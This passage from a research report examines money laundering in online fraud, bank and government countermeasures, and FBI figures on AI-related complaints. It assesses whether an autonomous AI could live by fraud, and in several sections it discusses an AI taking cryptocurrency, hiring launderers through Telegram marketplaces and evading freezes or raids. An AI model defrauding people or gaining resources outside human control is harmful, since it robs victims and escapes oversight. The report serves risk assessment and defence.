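Scammers can also pay for an identity that has already passed a check. *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026) lists the goods on sale in three criminal marketplaces, including phone cards with real-name verification, rented accounts, AI face swaps and help unblocking exchange accounts. The trade shows that a determined criminal can get past identity checks at a price. It also suggests that forgeries don't always work, because few people would pay to rent a real identity if a generated one worked.

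### How much the banks freeze

Thieves need to move stolen money quickly once it arrives, because the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze it and tries to follow any that has already moved to a second account. Thieves who take over a victim's bank account can make freezing and tracing the money harder by sending 50 or more payments to different banks at once.

The table shows the team's results for 2025. The figure for domestic losses comes from the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, and the international figure is the overall total minus domestic losses.

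| Transfers | Cases | Amount sent | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

These results cover only the cases the team took up, which averaged about $300,000 each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts total reported losses from online fraud in 2025 at more than $17.7 billion. The $679 million is a little under 4 per cent of that. The true share is higher, since banks also stop and recall payments without the FBI, but most of the money people report losing evidently isn't stopped or recalled.

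Launderers can also be slow to move stolen money. In August 2025, homebuyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when the Recovery Asset Team contacted the bank.

### Conversion to cryptocurrency

Money that gets past the banks is often converted into cryptocurrency. Ordinary exchanges can convert it, but they normally check their customers' identities and can freeze their funds. Informal traders skip the checks and charge more than the market rate. According to Chainalysis, some mules withdraw cash and convert it, while others meet dealers in person.

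The coins can then go to an unhosted wallet, which no company runs and which anyone with the cryptographic key controls. The Financial Action Task Force sets the international standards against money laundering. It highlighted misuse through such wallets and through direct transfers between users in a 2026 report on stablecoins, which are digital coins designed to hold a steady value. Transparency International U.S. (2026) cites that report as evidence that gaps in one country's rules can have effects worldwide.

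Most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so launderers split the coins among many wallets and later recombine them. Chainalysis found that dealers who openly sell coins from crime sometimes discount them by 10 to 20 per cent to compensate buyers for the risk of seizure or prosecution. Some of these services use software to make the exchange after a customer enters an amount and a destination. In late 2025, they cleared their largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes. The time mules took was much less predictable because each had to make the payments by hand.

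Suppose a thief steals a sum $V$, loses a share $f$ to freezes and sells the rest at a discount $d$. The thief keeps

$$K = V(1-f)(1-d)$$

With a 4 per cent loss to freezes and a 10 per cent discount, a stolen $100,000 becomes about $86,000. With 58 per cent frozen and a 20 per cent discount, it becomes about $34,000. Mules' commissions would reduce both figures. Both are averages over many thefts, and a single thief is more likely to keep nearly everything or lose it all. Still, a quick report to the bank can cost a thief far more than the discount does.

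### The marketplaces that sell laundering

A scammer who can't launder money can pay somebody who can. Laundering is a substantial industry, though estimates of its size vary. Chainalysis estimates that launderers handled more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency from all kinds of crime in 2025, including $16.1 billion that went through Chinese-language networks. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* cites the $16.1 billion figure alongside an estimate of over $100 billion for the same networks from TRM, another tracing company. The two companies may be counting different wallets or transactions.

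Buyers find many of the launderers through "guarantee marketplaces", mostly on the messaging service Telegram. Criminals who have never met have good reason to expect each other to cheat, so the marketplace holds money from both, d'Eon explains. The seller first leaves a deposit in USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether. The buyer then pays the marketplace, which keeps the payment until both sides confirm the deal. If they disagree, the marketplace decides who is right and can take the seller's deposit.

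Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, made this model common after its launch in 2021. Its transactions totaled more than $27 billion according to D'Eon, or $31 billion according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). Both totals include the many other things sold on the marketplace besides laundering. US officials accused the wider group of laundering at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025 (AML Intelligence, 2025).

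In May 2025 FinCEN named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern", and Telegram shut down the marketplace. That October, FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) barred American banks from holding accounts for the group. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay Service, a Cambodian company, and to any successor, to stop the group from evading it.

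The sellers moved to other marketplaces. Within weeks, more than 30 were competing for them, and activity at one, Tudou Guarantee, rose roughly seventyfold. Tudou closed in January 2026 after handling about $12 billion. American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* reports that its activity had collapsed the day after Cambodian authorities arrested Chen Zhi, an alleged scam tycoon linked to the marketplace. Three rivals then claimed to have bought Tudou's assets, but much of the trade went to an older competitor, Xinbi Guarantee.

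In September 2026 the US government sanctioned Xinbi and seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets connected to it. Reddick reports that by then Xinbi had more than 4,600 sellers and had processed at least $24 billion. The seizure equals about 0.2 per cent of that total, though most of the money had passed through Xinbi long before. Losing its Telegram channels may hurt the marketplace more than losing the money. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, expected Xinbi to try to relaunch but to find it very difficult.

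### Spending the money, and the Prince Group seizure

The case against Chen Zhi shows how stolen money can be laundered and spent. Chen founded Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that, according to American prosecutors, secretly ran scam compounds. He denies all the charges. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, published in October 2025, alleges that the group laundered money through professional launderers and its own gambling and cryptocurrency-mining businesses. A network in Brooklyn allegedly helped to move money from more than 250 victims. Prince Group also allegedly paid officials to leave it alone, and Chen and his associates allegedly spent some of the proceeds on yachts, private jets and a Picasso.

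The mining business is the closest thing in these allegations to an AI buying compute. Mining uses computers to earn new coins, and Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost", since stolen money paid for the mining. If the allegation is true, a criminal group turned the proceeds of fraud into a large computing business, with people and companies to buy and house the machines, although Bitcoin-mining machines can't run a language model.

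Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. A few months earlier, a $225 million seizure linked to a romance-baiting scheme had set a record, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025).

The larger seizure supports only limited conclusions. The bitcoin had been in unhosted wallets, and prosecutors say Chen personally held the keys. It was stolen in a hack in December 2020, when it was worth about $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that the US government had not explained how it later got the coins. As of March 2026, dozens of parties, including Chen, were claiming the coins in court, and the coins' value had fallen to roughly $9 billion.

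The case therefore shows that someone who obtains the keys to a private wallet can take everything in it, but not that governments can routinely seize coins from one. An AI's wallet would have the same weakness, and the AI would have to keep its keys on a computer that somebody else might own.

### An AI that takes cryptocurrency directly

An AI could avoid the banks by having victims pay in cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues point out that it needs only a private key to hold the coins. The victim passes any identity check at the exchange, buys the coins and sends them, so the AI doesn't need a money mule.

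Victims already pay scammers in cryptocurrency on a large scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*, the FBI recorded about $11.4 billion in losses paid in cryptocurrency in 2025, more than half of all reported losses from online crime. More than $333 million went through Bitcoin ATMs, mostly from people over 60. Receiving the money is therefore a much smaller obstacle in a romance-baiting scam than in business email compromise, where an employee normally expects to pay into a bank account. However, the AI has to persuade the victim to make an unfamiliar kind of payment, perhaps after the exchange has warned them about scams.

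An AI that held stolen money in cryptocurrency to pay regular server bills would risk either a freeze or a sharp fall in price, depending on the coin. Tether can freeze USDT in any wallet, and did so with Xinbi's. Xinbi's administrators called the freeze "arbitrary" and said they would move to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, but its price can fall sharply, as the claimants to Chen's coins found.

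The AI then has to spend the coins. Some sellers of computing accept cryptocurrency, but a careful seller can trace a payment back to a reported scam and refuse it, so an AI might need laundering even if it never used a bank. The criminal marketplaces that d'Eon examined sell servers, including "bulletproof" hosting, whose operators ignore complaints about abuse. Such servers could host a fake investment site, but their sellers don't advertise the specialised processors that a large model needs. An AI would probably have to buy from an ordinary provider or make do with a small model.

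### Is laundering the real bottleneck?

The difficulty of laundering money, more than that of persuading victims, would probably stop an AI from living by fraud. In the scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, the senior 13 per cent of staff handled laundering. The New York prosecutors allege that two of their three named defendants were responsible for it. Bank accounts need owners, mules have to act in person, and a single freeze can wipe out weeks of work.

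Most scammers pay someone else to launder their money. A buyer on a guarantee marketplace sends text messages to strangers and pays in cryptocurrency, which an AI agent could plausibly do. The buyer needs no reputation, because the marketplace holds the money. A launderer who takes a share of the proceeds may not require payment in advance, so the AI could start with very little money. Sellers also have no obvious way to tell that a customer is software, and may have no reason to care.

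This reply is convincing for cryptocurrency, where some services already run without human negotiation. It is weaker for bank transfers, which need a mule who is available that day and someone to answer when the bank asks why a stranger has sent $2 million. One seller quoted by Chainalysis offered same-day work only if enough mules could be found, and charged about $4,200 extra for long journeys. The marketplaces are also unreliable. Huione, Tudou and Xinbi all closed or lost their main channels between May 2025 and September 2026, and an AI with money in escrow at the time could have lost it.

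The sale of laundering services suggests that, for an AI that takes cryptocurrency, laundering is more like an expense and a recurring risk than an absolute barrier. But nobody appears to have documented an AI finding and paying a launderer without a person directing it.

### Does a hired launderer count as a partner?

An AI that hires a launderer still meets the definition of autonomous resource acquisition, as long as it gives the directions. That condition is harder to meet if the AI depends on one person. A launderer who controlled its only route to usable money could demand a larger share, choose which frauds it ran, or threaten to expose it. The launderer would then be directing at least part of the operation. Having many launderers to choose from helps to prevent this, so the size of the market affects the AI's independence as well as its laundering costs.

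This definition counts an AI as acting on its own even if it needs criminals to handle its money. That is reasonable because human scammers also depend on launderers they have never met, and nobody concludes that the launderers are running the scams. The dependence does matter for stopping such an AI, since investigators can arrest a launderer, offer a mule leniency in return for information, or pose as either.

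## How banks, companies and governments respond to impersonation fraud

Most defences against impersonation fraud check something that a better imitation can't change, such as the number a call comes from, the name on the receiving account, or whether a second employee agrees to the payment. Few depend on recognising a fake voice or face. Where these checks apply, a fraudster may gain little from using a flawless voice clone instead of a mediocre one. But many payments don't go through these checks, and governments can take years to extend them.

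### Checks inside a company

A call-back interrupts the trust stage. An employee who receives an unusual request ends the conversation and calls the person who appeared to make it, using the number in the company directory because the fraudster may control any number given in the email. At Arup, contact with head office exposed the fraud, but only after the employee had made all 15 transfers.

Two-person approval interrupts fraud at the payment stage by requiring one employee to enter a transfer and another, ideally one who took no part in the conversation, to release it. A check of this kind stopped the $2.85 million transfer in the New York case. Two-person approval adds no protection if the second employee approves every request. An AI could also call both employees at once in the voices of two different executives, though the plan would fail if either employee called the real executive.

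British figures give these checks some indirect support. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, records £5.6 million of losses to "CEO fraud" in 2025, down from £11.9 million in 2024, while cases fell from 277 to 197. Voice cloning was already cheap, but it evidently didn't cause a wave of these thefts in Britain. However, the totals are so small that a single theft the size of the one at Arup (about £20 million) would have more than quadrupled the 2025 losses. The figures also don't cover how many companies use call-backs, so something else may have caused the fall.

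### Checks on the caller and the account

Caller authentication is meant to stop fraudsters from displaying somebody else's number, a trick that helps them at the contact and trust stages. In the American system, the phone company where a call begins attaches a digital signature recording how sure it is that the caller may use the number shown, and the company receiving the call checks that signature. US regulators required large phone companies to adopt this system by the end of June 2021, yet Sharon Brightwell's phone displayed her daughter's number during the scam call in July 2025. Older equipment along the route can remove the signature, and even a valid signature applies only to the number, not to the caller's identity. A fraudster can also call from his own number and give an excuse for it, as the Ferrari impostor did.

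In name-matching, a customer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the payee's name and account number belong together, and warns the customer before they pay if they don't. Britain's largest banks introduced this in 2020. It should be most useful against invoice fraud, where the victim means to pay a real supplier and the fraudster substitutes another account. British losses to invoice fraud fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases halved. Name-matching probably contributed, but the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to it rather than to other changes.

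Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year. A fraudster can get around the check by giving the victim the money mule's real name and a reason for paying that person. The check also can't be used for payments to cryptocurrency addresses, because they have no name to match.

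### Delaying a payment

Delaying a payment gives a frightened or infatuated person time to talk to somebody else. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have good reason to suspect fraud. Some banks have specialist staff phone the customer during this time, which they call "breaking the spell". Victims of romance scams in Britain made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, so a bank usually has several chances to step in.

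Bank branches have an older version of this control, in which staff who suspect a scam call the police while the customer is still there. UK Finance credits the scheme with saving £58.8 million in 2025. But only about 6 per cent of the money lost to this type of fraud that year was sent from a branch, while more than half was sent through mobile banking, where staff can't see the customer.

Singapore went further in July 2025, when its police gained the power to order banks to restrict the account of someone who is being scammed and refuses to believe it. This could stop a victim who completely trusts an AI companion from sending money, if somebody notices in time.

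### Britain's reimbursement rule

Banks have long had to refund customers for most payments made from their accounts without permission. It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when a fraudster persuades customers to send the money themselves, as in most of the scams described so far. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud.

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund individuals, very small businesses and charities for payments that fraudsters tricked them into making, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. Banks can refuse if the customer was grossly careless, but the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care. In the first 18 months, firms refunded 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the rule covers.

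Refunding a victim doesn't take the money back from the thief, so the rule can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to improve their other controls. The new liability for receiving banks is the part most relevant to an AI that relies on mule accounts. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, describes one firm whose chief executive reviewed its defences because of the rule. The firm added machine-learning models, payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50 per cent below its forecast.

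### Did fraud in Britain fall?

Frontier Economics compared the year after the rule began with April to December 2023, before banks started preparing for it. After allowing for a regular summer peak, the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was about 21 per cent lower in the later period, equivalent to £73 million a year. Banks' extra costs were between £44 million and £56 million a year.

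UK Finance's totals rose instead, from £459.7 million in 2023 to £576.4 million in 2025. Much of the disagreement comes from how scams are dated. Frontier Economics counted each scam when it happened and included only those reported within six months. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, which may be much later, because victims of investment scams can take 18 months on average to report them. Investment scams account for £113.7 million of the £116.7 million increase, so many of the cases that raised the 2025 total probably began before the rule took effect.

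Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the rise in fraud in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports UK Finance figures showing that losses to authorised payment fraud rose 22 per cent from a year earlier, to £316 million, and cases rose 25 per cent. By then the rule had been in force for well over a year. About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that never arrive and so usually finds out fairly soon. The number of scams is probably growing again, although most of them are small.

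It's also uncertain how much of the earlier fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence that it had an effect is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and some were adding basic controls that others already had. Still, several firms told Frontier Economics that the prospect of paying refunds drove their investment.

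Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the British rule doesn't cover. The rule excludes foreign transfers, and estimated losses to scams using them rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, the increase would offset a little over half of the £73 million reduction, though the two figures use different dates. The rule also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and cryptocurrency is the form of payment that would suit an AI best. Losses through these payments rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began in 2023, before the rule, so the rule can't have caused all of it.

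### Rules in Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Other governments have chosen different rules about who must act and who must pay.

| Place | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays the victim | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Domestic transfers only |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | A bank or phone company that failed in a listed duty | Excludes payments the victim chose to make |
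| Australia | Most duties begin on 31 March 2027 | A bank, phone company or platform that broke its duties | Many duties require only "reasonable steps" |
| European Union | Parliament's final vote due on 14 December 2026 | The victim's bank | Covers only fraudsters posing as that bank |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers phishing in which a fraudster empties the victim's account. If the bank failed in a duty, such as sending an alert about the transaction, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block a fake text message, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework. The framework would apply to an AI agent that steals a login and makes the transfer itself, but not to a romance-baiting scam, in which the victim sends the money.

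Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers a wider group of companies. The government designated banks, phone companies and some digital platforms in May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). They must try to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and a breach can cost up to A$50 million. Victims will also be able to sue. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), another law firm, reports a proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically. The regulator, ASIC (*Scams Prevention Framework*), gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for companies to join a common complaints scheme and expects further duties by the end of 2027. The framework has therefore had little time to affect losses.

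The European Commission proposed the EU's payments reform in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal in November 2025. The member states approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*), and a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December. The new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from about the end of 2028. A parent who pays a caller with a child's cloned voice will have no right to a refund under the regulation's impersonation rule, because the caller didn't pose as the parent's bank.

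The regulation does include controls that would affect other scams. Customers will be able to set payment limits, and an increase will normally take effect only after four hours, so a fraudster on the phone can't talk someone into raising the limit and emptying the account at once. Phone and internet companies will have to act against faked numbers and email addresses.

### Duties on platforms

Duties on platforms interrupt fraud when the scammer first contacts the victim, before trust has formed. UK Finance says 66 per cent of British cases in 2025 began online, but these accounted for only 32 per cent of losses. UK Finance represents banks, so it has an interest in making technology companies share the cost. It also describes a trial in which information from banks helped a large platform detect 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements.

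The EU's reform would make platforms reimburse banks for refunds to fraud victims if the platforms knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. A technology industry group called this approach "dangerous and misguided", according to Finextra. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Stricter checks on advertisers would have hindered the Indonesian dating scam, which found its victims through paid advertisements. Such checks would probably be harder to pass for an AI with no legal identity than for a gang.

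### Can the controls keep up with an AI?

The case for the controls is that they verify channels and accounts, so better imitation gains little. British losses fit this fairly well:

| Type of scam | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Posing as a chief executive | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| Romance | £30.9m | £36.5m | £39.2m |
| Purchase | £64.1m | £85.9m | £118.1m |
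| Investment | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m |

The first two depend on posing as someone the victim could check with directly, and losses from both fell while voice cloning became cheap. UK Finance attributes the fall in police and bank impersonation to public warnings and to messages shown during payment, which work whatever the caller sounds like.

The same table also shows the weakness of the argument. Scams that don't involve copying a real person grew, and the checks are much less useful against them. A woman who sends money to a man she met online intends to pay him, and there is no head office she can call to check who he is. An AI trying to make money would have good reason to choose this kind of fraud.

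Laws change more slowly than AI. The Commission proposed its reform in 2023, and it is still not law. In that time, the agents METR tests have gone from failing to set up a Bitcoin wallet to completing weeks of programming work. Rules also differ between neighbouring countries and sometimes within a single country. In June 2026 a US House committee advanced bills to give banks more freedom to fight payment fraud, after a dispute about whether federal standards should replace state ones, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Gain New Fraud Tools as House Panel Advances Payments Bills* (2026).

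Banks can respond faster than legislators because they can change their fraud models or hold more payments without a new law. But some banks respond more slowly than others. Before the British rule, the firms that received the most fraud took in 25 to 40 times as much of it, relative to their total payments, as those that received the least. A fraudster needs only one bank with weak controls, and an AI could compare hundreds of banks' published procedures in an afternoon.

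Testing a bank's defences is harder than reading about them. A failed message costs a few cents and an AI can rewrite it at once, but a failed transfer may lose it a money mule's account that took days to obtain. British banks and their partners disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025. An AI's speed is therefore a large advantage when it is winning a victim's trust, but a much smaller one when it has to receive money through a bank. Speed helps it more if the victim pays in cryptocurrency, which many of the new rules barely cover.

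### Raids and warnings

Police can raid a scam compound because it needs buildings and hundreds of workers. In April 2026, police in Dubai and Thailand arrested at least 276 people in an operation with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security. The operation dismantled at least nine scam centres, which targeted Americans with fake cryptocurrency investments (IRS, *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*, 2026). American prosecutors charged six alleged managers, recruiters and workers, two of whom were still fugitives.

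An AI acting alone would have no compound to raid and no staff to arrest. It would still depend on servers, accounts and wallets, which companies and governments can shut down or freeze once they find them, but a copy running elsewhere might carry on. The April operation took a long investigation and cooperation between governments that often disagree, so raids are unlikely to keep up with a scam that can move to another server in minutes.

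The FBI can warn scam victims without finding the scammer. Through Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, it identifies people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and tells them so. By April 2026 it had warned almost 9,000 people and estimated that this had saved them $562 million, or roughly $62,000 each. Nobody can know exactly how much they would otherwise have sent, and the total is small compared with the $11.4 billion in cryptocurrency losses that the FBI recorded in 2025 alone. But such a warning could stop the payments whether a trafficked worker or an AI was writing the messages.

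## How much reported fraud can be attributed to AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first in the series with a section on AI. The bureau received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of these complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million. That is about 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses.

These are the best official figures for the United States, but they count complaints that mention AI. They don't measure how much criminals would have stolen without AI, which could be much less or much more than $893 million.

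### Why the AI complaints involve larger losses

The average AI-related complaint reported a loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Investment fraud, which causes very large losses, makes up much more of the AI group, so the difference does not show that AI nearly doubles what a scammer can take.

| | AI-related complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud as a share of complaints | 19% | 7% |
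| Investment fraud as a share of losses | 71% | 41% |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |

Suppose AI-related complaints had the same average losses as all complaints within each type, and differed only in how many concerned investments. Their overall average would then be

$$0.195 \times \$118{,}500 + 0.805 \times \$13{,}100 \approx \$34{,}000$$

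The mix of crime types accounts for about two thirds of the gap. This share is approximate because the FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints. AI may explain some of the rest, but scammers who use AI may also choose richer victims, and people who lose a lot of money may think harder about how it happened.

The frauds best known for using AI make up little of the total. Companies attributed $30 million in business email compromise losses to AI, in 135 complaints. Romance and confidence scam complaints that mentioned AI involved $19 million in losses, and the FBI puts losses to calls from someone posing as a relative in distress at a little over $5 million. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the total.

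### What "AI related" means

The FBI applies its AI label when the information someone reports "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and may add or change labels, but the definition doesn't require anyone to examine a recording or a message. The FBI says on its website that it uses such labels "for tracking purposes only".

Some news coverage presented these mentions of AI as confirmed AI use. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud". The FBI's wording is also inconsistent, since it defines the category as complaints that refer to AI but describes scams "involving AI" in the text.

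The definition is broad enough to include scams that claimed to involve AI but didn't use it. Someone who loses $50,000 to a fake "AI trading bot" will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the bot never existed and a person wrote every message. The FBI doesn't publish how many complaints are like this. Investment fraud makes up most of the $893 million in AI losses, so these complaints could account for a substantial part of the total.

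### Errors in both directions

Victims often cannot tell that a scammer used AI. The scam insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described using ChatGPT daily, but a victim would see only fluent English. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 and attributes them largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. If all those groups used a language model, AI-related losses from this type of fraud alone would be eight times the official total for AI-related losses.

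The FBI also argues that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, citing the gap in its own figures between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud. The FBI is probably right, but the insiders' accounts are better evidence than this gap, which would also appear if most investment scammers never used AI.

Age may also affect who mentions AI. People over 60 filed 20 per cent of all complaints but only 14 per cent of the AI-related ones. Scammers may use AI on older people less often, or older people may be less likely to suspect it.

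Victims can also blame AI for something a person did. In a study by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who expected fakes took about a third of the real voices for AI. A victim looking back on a call from someone who posed as her daughter is in a similar position, because she now knows the caller was an impostor and has probably read about voice cloning. She may also find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced technology than by a stranger's acting.

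SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". This is only right if missed cases outweigh mistaken ones. Let $p$ be the share of complaints in which the criminal really used AI, $s$ the chance that the victim then mentions it, and $f$ the chance that a victim mentions AI when the criminal didn't use it. The share of complaints that mention AI is

$$m = ps + (1-p)f, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

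In the FBI's figures, 2.2 per cent of complaints mention AI ($m$). Suppose that only 5 per cent of victims notice and mention AI when it was used ($s$). If none of the other victims wrongly blames AI ($f$ = 0), criminals used it in 44 per cent of cases. That share falls to 30 per cent if $f$ is 1 per cent, and to about 7 per cent if $f$ is 2 per cent. Nobody appears to have measured either $s$ or $f$ among real complainants, so the official count hardly narrows down how often criminals use AI.

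### Multiplying for unreported fraud

Many victims never complain to anyone, which is a separate problem from failing to recognise AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) tries to correct for this underreporting by multiplying the FBI's figures by 7.1, which raises AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The multiplier comes from a 2017 government survey in which about 14 per cent of fraud victims, or about one in 7.1, had reported the crime to law enforcement.

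The survey reasonably supports the claim that official totals are too low, but it is a poor basis for estimating AI-enabled fraud because it covered financial fraud in general, five years before ChatGPT. It also counted victims rather than dollars. People who lose their savings are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $50, and if so, multiplying reported losses by 7.1 overstates the total.

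The federation multiplies all losses by seven, so AI's share stays at 4.3 per cent. The multiplier also inflates the losses from any fake trading bots among the complaints.

### What would have happened without AI

AI's uplift to fraud is the difference between what criminals stole with it and what they would have stolen by attempting the same frauds without it, using human translators, ordinary impostors and more staff. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure this, because a scammer may have used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a message that would have worked anyway.

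Suppose total losses are $L$, a share $a$ of them comes from scams that used AI, and AI lets those scammers take a fraction $g$ more than they otherwise would. A scammer who would have stolen $100 then steals $100(1+g), so the losses due to AI are

$$E = L \times a \times \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The table applies this to the FBI's total of $20.9 billion. The uplifts are invented for illustration, as is the 80 per cent.

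| Share of losses from scams that used AI | Uplift | Losses due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (complaints that mention AI) | 25% | $0.2 billion |
| 35% (all cryptocurrency investment fraud) | 25% | $1.5 billion |
| 35% | 100% | $3.7 billion |
| 80% | 100% | $8.4 billion |

All four estimates start from the same total, but the largest is more than 40 times the smallest. Anyone who gives a single figure for the cost of AI fraud has assumed values for $a$ and $g$, usually without stating them.

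Experiments don't settle the value of $g$, because it depends on what the scammer would have done without AI. In Czybik and colleagues' test, the AI's targeted emails did better than generic ones but much worse than a researcher's. AI would help a scammer a great deal if they would otherwise send generic emails. It might make the emails worse if the scammer would otherwise write careful ones, though they could send far more of them.

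Yearly totals of losses reported to the FBI are rough evidence against a very large early effect of AI on fraud, but they are compatible with a moderate one. Losses grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. They then grew by 21 per cent in 2023, 33 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2025. If AI had caused a sudden surge in fraud, growth should have sped up. But other things changed too, such as cryptocurrency prices, and the increase in dollars was larger in 2025 ($4.3 billion) than in 2022 ($3.4 billion).

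A small uplift would also be weak evidence about whether AI could commit fraud alone. If a scam compound replaced 200 workers with a language model and kept stealing the same amount, $g$ would be zero because AI added nothing to the losses, even though it now did all the work of those 200 people. Conversely, better translation might let a gang reach a new country and double its income while people still run the scam. Total losses don't show who did which tasks, so they can't establish whether AI did the difficult part.

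### Deloitte's $40 billion

The consulting firm Deloitte published a widely repeated forecast that generative AI could enable fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure can hardly be AI fraud alone, since the FBI's total for every kind of internet crime that year was $12.5 billion, but many readers take both figures to mean money stolen with AI. Equipment Finance News reported that Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, described it as growth in overall US fraud losses from $12.5 billion.

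Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks for its exposure to generative AI. It then assigned each type a growth rate under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, based on past trends and the views of its own fraud specialists. Its note on the method includes neither the scores nor the growth rates, so outsiders can't check them. The Daily Hodl (2024) reports $30 billion as the base case, which suggests that the widely cited $40 billion figure comes from the aggressive scenario.

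The forecast has been fairly accurate so far if it is read as covering all fraud. Losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025 and would reach $30 billion in 2027 if they grew by 20 per cent a year, but they would have to grow by 38 per cent a year to reach $40 billion.

That success says almost nothing about AI, however. Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses rose from $6.9 billion to $12.5 billion, a factor of about 1.8. Someone who had never heard of generative AI could have assumed the same growth over each of the next two-year periods:

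$$\$12.5 \text{ billion} \times 1.81 \times 1.81 \approx \$41 \text{ billion}$$

A later Deloitte forecast uses data from another agency, the Federal Trade Commission, and covers the 20 types of fraud most likely to involve victims sending the money themselves. In its baseline scenario, losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16 per cent a year, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts cover different frauds, so they don't contradict each other, but the earlier, much-quoted figure depends on what it includes.

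The meaning of the $40 billion figure has changed as people have repeated it, even within Deloitte. Deloitte's Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험* (2024), describes both the 2023 and 2027 figures as losses to fraud "based on" generative AI. ScamVerify, a company that sells scam detection, puts global AI-enabled fraud at $12.5 billion in 2025, rising to $40 billion in 2027, and credits Juniper Research and the credit bureau Experian.

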